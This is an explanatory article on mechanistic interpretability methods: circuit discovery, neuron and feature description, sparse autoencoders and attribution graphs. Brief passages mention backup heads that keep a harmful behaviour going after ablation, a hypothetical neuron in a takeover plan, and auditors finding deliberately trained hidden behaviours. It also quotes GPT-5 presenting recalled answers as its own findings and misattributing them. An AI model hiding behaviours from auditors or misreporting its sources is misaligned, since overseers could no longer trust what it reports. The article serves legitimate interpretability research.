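Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation by extrapolating in a straight line from the effect of a tiny change. The estimate is too high if the effect levels off and too low if it starts slowly. Suppose that moving an activation a fraction $t$ of the way from its clean value to its corrupted value changes the score by $2t - t^2$. The full replacement, at $t = 1$, changes the score by 1, but the slope at $t = 0$ is 2, so the method estimates a change of 2. If the score changed by $t^2$ instead, the full replacement would still change it by 1, but the slope at $t = 0$ would be 0, so the method would estimate no change.

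Both problems occur in practice. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on a small model that completes the documentation of computer code. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and on average they were about twice as large as the measured effects. The worst cases they examined levelled off, as in the first example. Attribution patching can't use the KL divergence because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so every gradient is zero, as in the second example.

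Averaging the slope at several points along the way reduces the error. In both examples above, the average slope at $t$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is exactly 1. This technique, called integrated gradients, needs a backward pass for each point. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, Hanna and colleagues added it to attribution patching to get more faithful circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes. This would give the right answer for both examples, but real effects can follow more complicated curves.

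Despite its errors, attribution patching matched the circuits humans had found better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks Syed and colleagues tried. A method only has to rank the important edges above the rest to find a circuit, so a poor estimate of the size of each edge's effect may be good enough. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to make a shortlist of edges, then running ACDC on it. At one second per run, ACDC would take about 17 minutes on a shortlist of 1,000 edges, compared with nine hours without one.

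### How well automated search works now

Agreement with circuits that people found by hand is a weak test, and it can't be used for behaviours that nobody has explained that way. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), instead compares methods by how well their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Its tasks are name-finding, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and its largest model has eight billion weights.

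They use the faithfulness ratio $f$ from the start, in which 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. A method can look better or worse depending on how large a circuit it may keep, so they measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. From these they compute two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size. It rewards circuits that do the task well.
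- The circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and the line $f = 1$. It penalises any difference from the model, including doing the task better than the model does.

The distinction matters in cases like the one Nainani and colleagues found, where the name-finding circuit scored more than two and a half times as high as the full model. That result would raise the first score but count as a large error in the second. The second score is therefore more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

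The methods that did best on this benchmark were attribution patching and its relatives, and mask optimisation, which gives each edge an adjustable weight and trains the weights to keep as few edges as possible while preserving the behaviour. The benchmark ranks the methods but doesn't measure how close the best ones come to the true circuit, because nobody knows the true circuit of a real language model. So Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for name-finding, which let them check directly whether the methods found the right edges.

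Rai and colleagues found an error in which one high-scoring circuit combines two unrelated mechanisms. The error comes from how the researcher assembled the prompts, so a faster search does not prevent it.

Automated search also doesn't explain what the parts do. Conmy and colleagues leave that step to people, and researchers now hope to give it to AI agents. The name-finding circuit is a poor test of whether agents can do it, because an agent could recall the answer from its training data without investigating anything. A fair test needs a circuit that nobody has published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of head and presents them as findings from published work. GPT-5 also credits the discovery to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and the University of California,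 Berkeley.

### Parts that compensate for one another

Ablation tests a part's importance by removing it, so it can understate that importance when other parts compensate. Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads, which do most to put the right name into the output, and the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over their work. One head that normally lowers the right name's probability began to raise it.

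They suggest that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this. Lieberum and colleagues suspected similar compensation in Chinchilla, where some results from patching single components made little sense.

Compensation can make an important part look useless. If two heads carry the same signal and either one is enough, ablating just one of them changes nothing. ACDC would remove whichever head it tested first and then have to keep the other, so the order of testing would determine which head ended up in its circuit.

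Patching in both directions helps detect this. The table shows the share of the full effect a researcher would see when patching one head of a pair.

| | Corrupted activation into clean run | Clean activation into corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Both heads are needed | 100% | 0% |

Testing in only one direction would miss one kind of pair. Researchers can also measure each head's direct contribution to the output, which doesn't depend on how later heads react. Or they can ablate whole groups of heads at once, which is how researchers found the backup heads. These checks take extra runs, but far fewer than testing every combination.

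The problem is much less serious for predicting ordinary behaviour, with every head running, than for removing a harmful behaviour by switching off the part responsible. If backup heads take over, the harmful behaviour will continue.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Two different circuits can pass the same faithfulness test, which measures how close a circuit's score is to the full model's. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative heads and a few others. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is the better explanation, because its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46.

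In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues systematically studied whether a network's behaviour has a single explanation. They used networks trained on logical functions and small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Because they listed the circuits instead of searching for a good one, a poor search method can't explain these results. The problem may not be as severe in large language models, but no one can check by listing all their circuits.

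One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. If two circuits give the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters, a researcher can use either. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and add that anyone who needs a unique explanation will have to set stricter tests.

Stricter tests can distinguish the 13-head circuit from the 26-head one. Without the Name Mover Heads, the smaller circuit has nothing left to copy the name, so it implies that the model should fail, but the model actually loses only 5% of its score. Researchers can also look for a new input on which two candidate explanations disagree, and run the model on it. This takes little work once both explanations exist, but most projects produce only one.

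### Why nobody searches every possible circuit

Searching every possible circuit is infeasible for any real model, although it would avoid relying on estimates or on the order in which edges are tested. A graph with 32,000 edges has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible circuits, a number with more than 9,600 digits. We also can't simply judge the edges one by one, because the effect of removing an edge depends on which others have already been removed.

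In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham looked for algorithms that find the best circuit without trying them all. They studied many versions of the problem in networks made only of MLP layers, and proved that many are intractable. On the usual assumptions of complexity theory, any method that always solves one of these intractable versions correctly will, in the worst case, take impractically long as the network gets larger. For many versions, even finding an answer that is provably close to the best is intractable.

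These results concern worst cases, and trained models may be easier. Some versions of the problem are also tractable, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that answers to these more modest questions can still be useful. ACDC and attribution patching avoid the difficulty by giving up any guarantee. They return a circuit quickly, and researchers can then measure how faithful it is, but these methods can't establish that it is the smallest such circuit or that the model has no other mechanism for the same behaviour. Checking for other mechanisms runs into the same difficulty, which is why Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample.

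## Describing every neuron or feature in a model

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour and looks for the parts of the model responsible for it. Researchers can instead describe every part in advance, so that the descriptions are ready when someone asks about a behaviour. Whether this is practical depends first on the number of parts. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 MLP neurons, according to the Hindustan Times. At one minute per neuron, a person would need 5,120 hours to describe them all, or 128 forty-hour weeks.

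Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an open model released in 2025, is closer to the size of models people use. Its published configuration lists 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 neurons in total. At one minute per neuron, describing them all would take about 27,300 hours. A developer would need 98 people working full time to finish in seven weeks, the median time a leading model keeps its lead. One minute per neuron is optimistic, since this year a researcher was still revising the description of a neuron that researchers have known about since 2017.

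### Writing the descriptions automatically

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4. They applied the same procedure to every neuron in GPT-2 XL:

1. Find the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly. Show some of them to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
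2. Give GPT-4 the description and some other passages without the activations. Ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

A description's score can drop from good to poor if the neuron has one other, unrelated meaning. For example, if a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 10, 4 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 8, 0 and 0 from the description "the ship Titanic", the correlation is 0.92. If a fifth token unrelated to ships has a real activation of 10 and a predicted activation of 0, the correlation falls to 0.58.

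On a mixture of strongly activating and random passages, only 1.7% of the neurons had a description that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variation in their activations. On random passages alone, 0.2% did. A low score doesn't show whether the neuron has no simple meaning, GPT-4 missed the meaning, or GPT-4 found it but predicted the activations badly.

Automation removes most of the working time. If a model takes ten seconds to describe a neuron and can work on a thousand at once, it would describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL in under an hour and every neuron in Qwen3-32B in about four and a half hours. A person could then check a random sample of 500 descriptions in about a day. The difficulty is getting good descriptions, and nearly all of those produced in 2023 were poor.

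### Superposition

A neuron may be hard to describe because it helps represent many concepts. We can treat the activations of $d$ neurons as a point in $d$-dimensional space, and each concept as a direction in that space. If every concept had its own neuron, the directions would be at right angles and the model could represent at most $d$ concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more than $d$ concepts by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

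The 2023 essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. In a version with evenly spaced directions, each concept is 72° from the next, so "dog" could be at 0°, "apple" at 72° and "heart" at 144°. The two neurons' activations define a point, and the reading for each concept is how far that point lies along the concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and negative for "heart". The highest reading corresponds to the active concept, and a threshold can remove the others.

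If "dog" and "heart" are both active, their sum points exactly along "apple". The reading is then 0.62 for "apple", which is not active, and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that there must be far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. A space with thousands of dimensions instead of two also has many more directions that interfere only slightly with one another.

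Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For example, if a model has two neurons and represents two concepts in directions at 45° to them, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes this distinction in a glossary quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Barez and colleagues say that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They add that the usual tool for undoing superposition can find interpretable features even where there is none, so finding such features doesn't prove that a model uses superposition.

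### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activations $x$ and computes a strength for each feature:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which lets most features be completely inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

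$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. There are usually many more features than entries in $x$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild the activations from a mixture of thousands of features that would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

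The penalty also introduces errors. If one feature is active with strength 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength as 0.9. The error is worse in the example with five concepts, where the loss is lower for a concept that isn't present. "Dog" and "heart" at strength 1 each have a total strength of 2, while "apple" at 0.62 rebuilds the same activations with less than a third of the penalty.

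Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. They avoid the underestimate but still favour using one feature over two when both options give equally good reconstructions.

### What the features of Claude 3 Sonnet left out

The largest early test was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant, as Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts. This showed that the feature affected the output, which the researchers could not have learned from a list of passages that activate it.

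The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features left out up to 35%, which the model may still use in its computation. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active, which left roughly 12 million. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them among these. They thought finding every feature with their methods would take more computing than training the model had.

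Sparse autoencoders also make the list longer. At one minute each, 12 million features would take about 200,000 hours to describe, nearly 40 times as long as the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Researchers therefore need automated descriptions for features too, and descriptions of the same feature can conflict. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, has three descriptions of one feature of Qwen3-32B. The first is just "the impact, the most, the risks". The second is about common function words such as "the" and "is", and the third is about words that often begin sentences.

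Confidence in the method fell in 2024 and 2025. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay from September 2026, gives several reasons. Different teams found different features in the same model. Features were also vaguer than their labels. One labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. In practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods.

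### The argument for going back to neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. This removes one reason for using an autoencoder, because a circuit made of neurons need not be much larger than one made of features.

On 15 October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and contributed to both the 2023 OpenAI project and the best-known early evidence for polysemantic neurons. He now thinks he and others misread that evidence.

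His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, which fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He says both contain a V shape. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

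A clever person can find a common theme in almost any list, so the V-shape description needs to predict which images make the neuron fire. The Hindustan Times mentions that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Images like these are a fair test if Cammarata settled on the description before he looked at them, but much weaker evidence if he used them to arrive at it.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smallest versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different types. This is evidence against the idea that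 models mix concepts because they run out of neurons, since the smallest versions should then have been the hardest to interpret.

Some evidence from this model counts against his view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that a sparse autoencoder could split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into separate features. This evidence is inconclusive, because an autoencoder with enough features can also split one broad concept into several narrow ones.

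Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. Since recursive generalization groups related patterns, a researcher has some hope of working out the connection, whereas superposition would group patterns because they rarely occur together.

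### Where the 90% comes from

Cammarata's best-known figure is about the poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Qwen3-32B and most other recent models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP, and $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights. The first factor, the gate, is near zero when $g \cdot x$ is well below zero, and close to $g \cdot x$ when that is large and positive. When the gate is open, the activation $a$ has the same sign as $u \cdot x$. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions, and different text can trigger each.

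In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had just one main meaning.

| | Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
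| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Requirement | Predicted activations correlate with the real ones above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, possibly with related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the first and last of these figures don't measure the same thing, though people have quoted them as if interpretability had improved from 1.7% to 90%. They come from different models, and a neuron can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages has one main function, but activations predicted from the description "the Titanic" alone might correlate poorly with the real ones.

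Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the percentage. If 10% of poles fail, 10–20% of neurons have at least one failing pole. The other 80–90% would have a single job at each pole, though for some of them the two jobs would be unrelated. GPT-2 XL uses an older type of neuron whose activation hardly goes below zero, so each neuron has in effect only one pole.

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the closest to a fair comparison. With 500 neurons, the margin of error from sampling is only about 4 points, so the difference between 1.7% and 70% can't be due to chance. Some of it may come from better tools, but some may also come from the switch from measuring a correlation to judging meaning.

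### Nanda's two objections

Nanda thinks this judgement was too generous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but said the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. In a footnote, Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata considers the exact figure less important than whether the things that share a neuron are related.

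"Trump and related things" may fairly describe what the neuron learned, but it is too loose for us to predict whether the neuron will fire for a particular senator.

Nanda's other objection, which he made to the Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Cammarata's team has yet to understand 2–4% of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles, or between about 66,000 and 131,000 of them. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour can't assume that these poles play no part in it.

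### Testing the descriptions by prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical paper, was published on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token and is a different model from the one in the essay. So the paper doesn't check the 90% figure directly, and it isn't an independent test of Cammarata's claims, since he is one of its authors. But it does replace "one main job" with things that can be measured.

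The researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The result partly answers the worry about weak activations, because ablating them does little harm to the model's predictions on average. But if a rare behaviour depended on them, losing it would barely change the average.

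They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- Another test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
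- From the descriptions, the researchers could generate text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first of these is the easiest, since a description as vague as "ships" would separate most passages about the Titanic from random text. The second requires predicting the strength of the activation on each token, much like the 2023 test, and also measures whether the errors affect the model. For someone who needs to predict behaviour, 73% is therefore more informative than 95%, though it applies only when the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues say that the descriptions become less precise as the activations get weaker.

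On the loose definition, they describe a neuron by its role in the rest of the model rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

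### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an independent study, followed on 23 November. Working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to using neurons for interpretability. For each objection, they looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. In their experiments, they switched neurons off and moved neurons' outputs to other layers.

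The first objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". The automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

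That 1% isn't comparable with Cammarata's figures, just as his aren't comparable with the 2023 figure. It counts cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts together, so it can leave out a neuron that fires on many unrelated subjects. Predicting both when the "John" neuron will fire and what effect it will have takes a description of its inputs and another of its output. A list that supports both kinds of prediction would therefore need two descriptions for every pole.

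The second objection is that a concept's representation may change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. But Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. The researchers found that they do, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

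Using neurons requires no training or labelled examples, which helps when time is short. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. These neurons did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

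### What a complete list would leave unknown

A perfect description of every neuron would still omit the attention heads. The name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 26 attention heads, so a list of neurons would include none of its parts.

The list would also leave out how the neurons work together. Suppose one neuron fires for requests about medicines, another fires for messages from children, and a later part of the model triggers a refusal only when both are active. The descriptions of both neurons could be accurate without mentioning refusals. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. The neurons in most pairs probably have little to do with each other, but descriptions of single neurons don't show which pairs matter, and a behaviour may depend on many more than two neurons.

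Features have the same limitation, because a sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, not how the model computed it. Researchers developed transcoders to imitate the computation itself for this reason. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledged that finding the features in Claude 3 Sonnet did not explain all the model's computations.

Even the "John" neuron, whose output is unusually clear, supports only a limited prediction. When it fires for the Gospel or the password cracker, it raises the probability of "John", but whether the model outputs "John" also depends on what its other neurons and attention heads add to the residual stream for that token.

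## Tracing how a model produced a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the parts of a model combined to produce its output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its arrows show how much each node raised or lowered later features and the output. Researchers can draw one without first assembling a dataset or guessing the mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

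### Building a copy that researchers can trace

Tracing influence through an MLP is difficult because its neurons are nonlinear, so doubling one input may change the output by any amount. A transcoder avoids this problem. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a short list of active features, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation.

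Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the squared error between the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

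The researchers then replace all the model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and leave the attention heads in place. They tested this replacement model on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about 50% of these prompts, which is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer.

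They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its activations at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. The outputs would match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is no evidence that the copy and the original work in the same way.

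### Turning the copy into a graph

With attention fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input of later ones. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt, added up over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. The arrows into a feature sum to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", −1 from some other feature and 0.5 from an error term. Its input is 4.5, and if that exceeds its threshold, its activation is also 4.5.

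Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They estimate each node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares of input along each path, then adding up the paths. If "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output node, and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", then "Texas" has an influence of 30% through that path. A direct arrow from "Texas" to the output worth 10% would raise this to 40%. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the arrows.

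Hundreds of nodes may remain. A researcher labels them by reading passages that activate each feature, then groups features that play a similar role into "supernodes". For example, on a prompt about an acronym, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can form one group, because only the word's first letter, D, matters there.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

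Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer as a single fact, or identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital.

The graph contains the two-step route. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin", and "capital" features activate "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

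These findings describe the copy, so the researchers tested them on the original model. They inhibited each group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital.

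The most informative test changed the intermediate step. The researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features where "Texas" had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the model only looks up a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger activation.

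The changes inside the model are weaker evidence than the changed answers. The intervention method holds earlier layers at values that agree with the graph, so some of the predicted effects are bound to appear. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important check.

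### Hours of work and a success rate of about a quarter

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the two papers, reports that tracing an answer takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture by intervening on the model can take longer.

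Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They don't give the number of prompts or define "satisfying", so the figure is their own impression of prompts they chose. The published examples, including the Dallas one, all come from the successful quarter.

If every prompt took one to two hours and a quarter succeeded, each success would take four to eight hours, not counting intervention tests. At that rate, one person working full time could explain 35 to 70 answers in the seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its lead, though each explanation covers only one token of a reply. The number would be higher if researchers could quickly recognise graphs that will not lead to an explanation.

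### The cost of training the transcoders

A team needs transcoders for its model before it can trace any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing this requires for two of Google's open models, in hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Tokens of training text | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| H100 hours | about 210 | about 3,844 |
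| Time on 64 H100s | 3.3 hours | 2.5 days |

The larger model has about 3.5 times as many weights but takes 18 times as much compute, partly because the estimate assumes more features and more text. Each figure covers one successful run and excludes failed attempts and time spent adjusting settings. Ameisen and colleagues give no estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest transcoder needed about 16 billion tokens.

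Storage and memory can be harder to arrange than computing time. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, calculates that storing the activations from every layer of a model with one billion weights takes over 130 terabytes for one billion tokens. Most researchers therefore have to generate and discard activations in smaller batches. The memory a cross-layer transcoder needs also grows with the square of the number of layers, because every feature has separate output weights for each later layer.

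Once a team has the transcoders, it can use them on any number of prompts. The estimate for Gemma 2 9B works out to less than four H100 hours per prompt over 1,000 prompts, so the researchers' time soon matters more than the computing time. A team without time to train transcoders can trace the model's own neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues expected this to work less well, but Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse as sparse autoencoder features, which makes this option more attractive.

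### Why attention went where it did

Fixing the attention patterns makes the arrows easy to calculate, but the graph then doesn't explain those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues tried the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph showed that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but it didn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part.

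The same gap affected a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the model's answer, "B", to the letter B next to the right date, but did not show how the model chose that option over the others.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair four months later. An attention head decides how strongly one token should draw on another by computing a score from the two tokens' activations. If we write each set of activations as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

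$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the token it may attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features led the head to attend from one token to the other.

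For the "Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from detecting the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

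With this fix, the number of routes through attention heads becomes too large to separate over many layers, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. Effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and the arrows may hold only very close to the prompt under study. How much a head attends to one token also depends on the other tokens available, and a researcher still has to look by hand for features that reduced its attention to those tokens.

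### Errors, silent features and skipped steps

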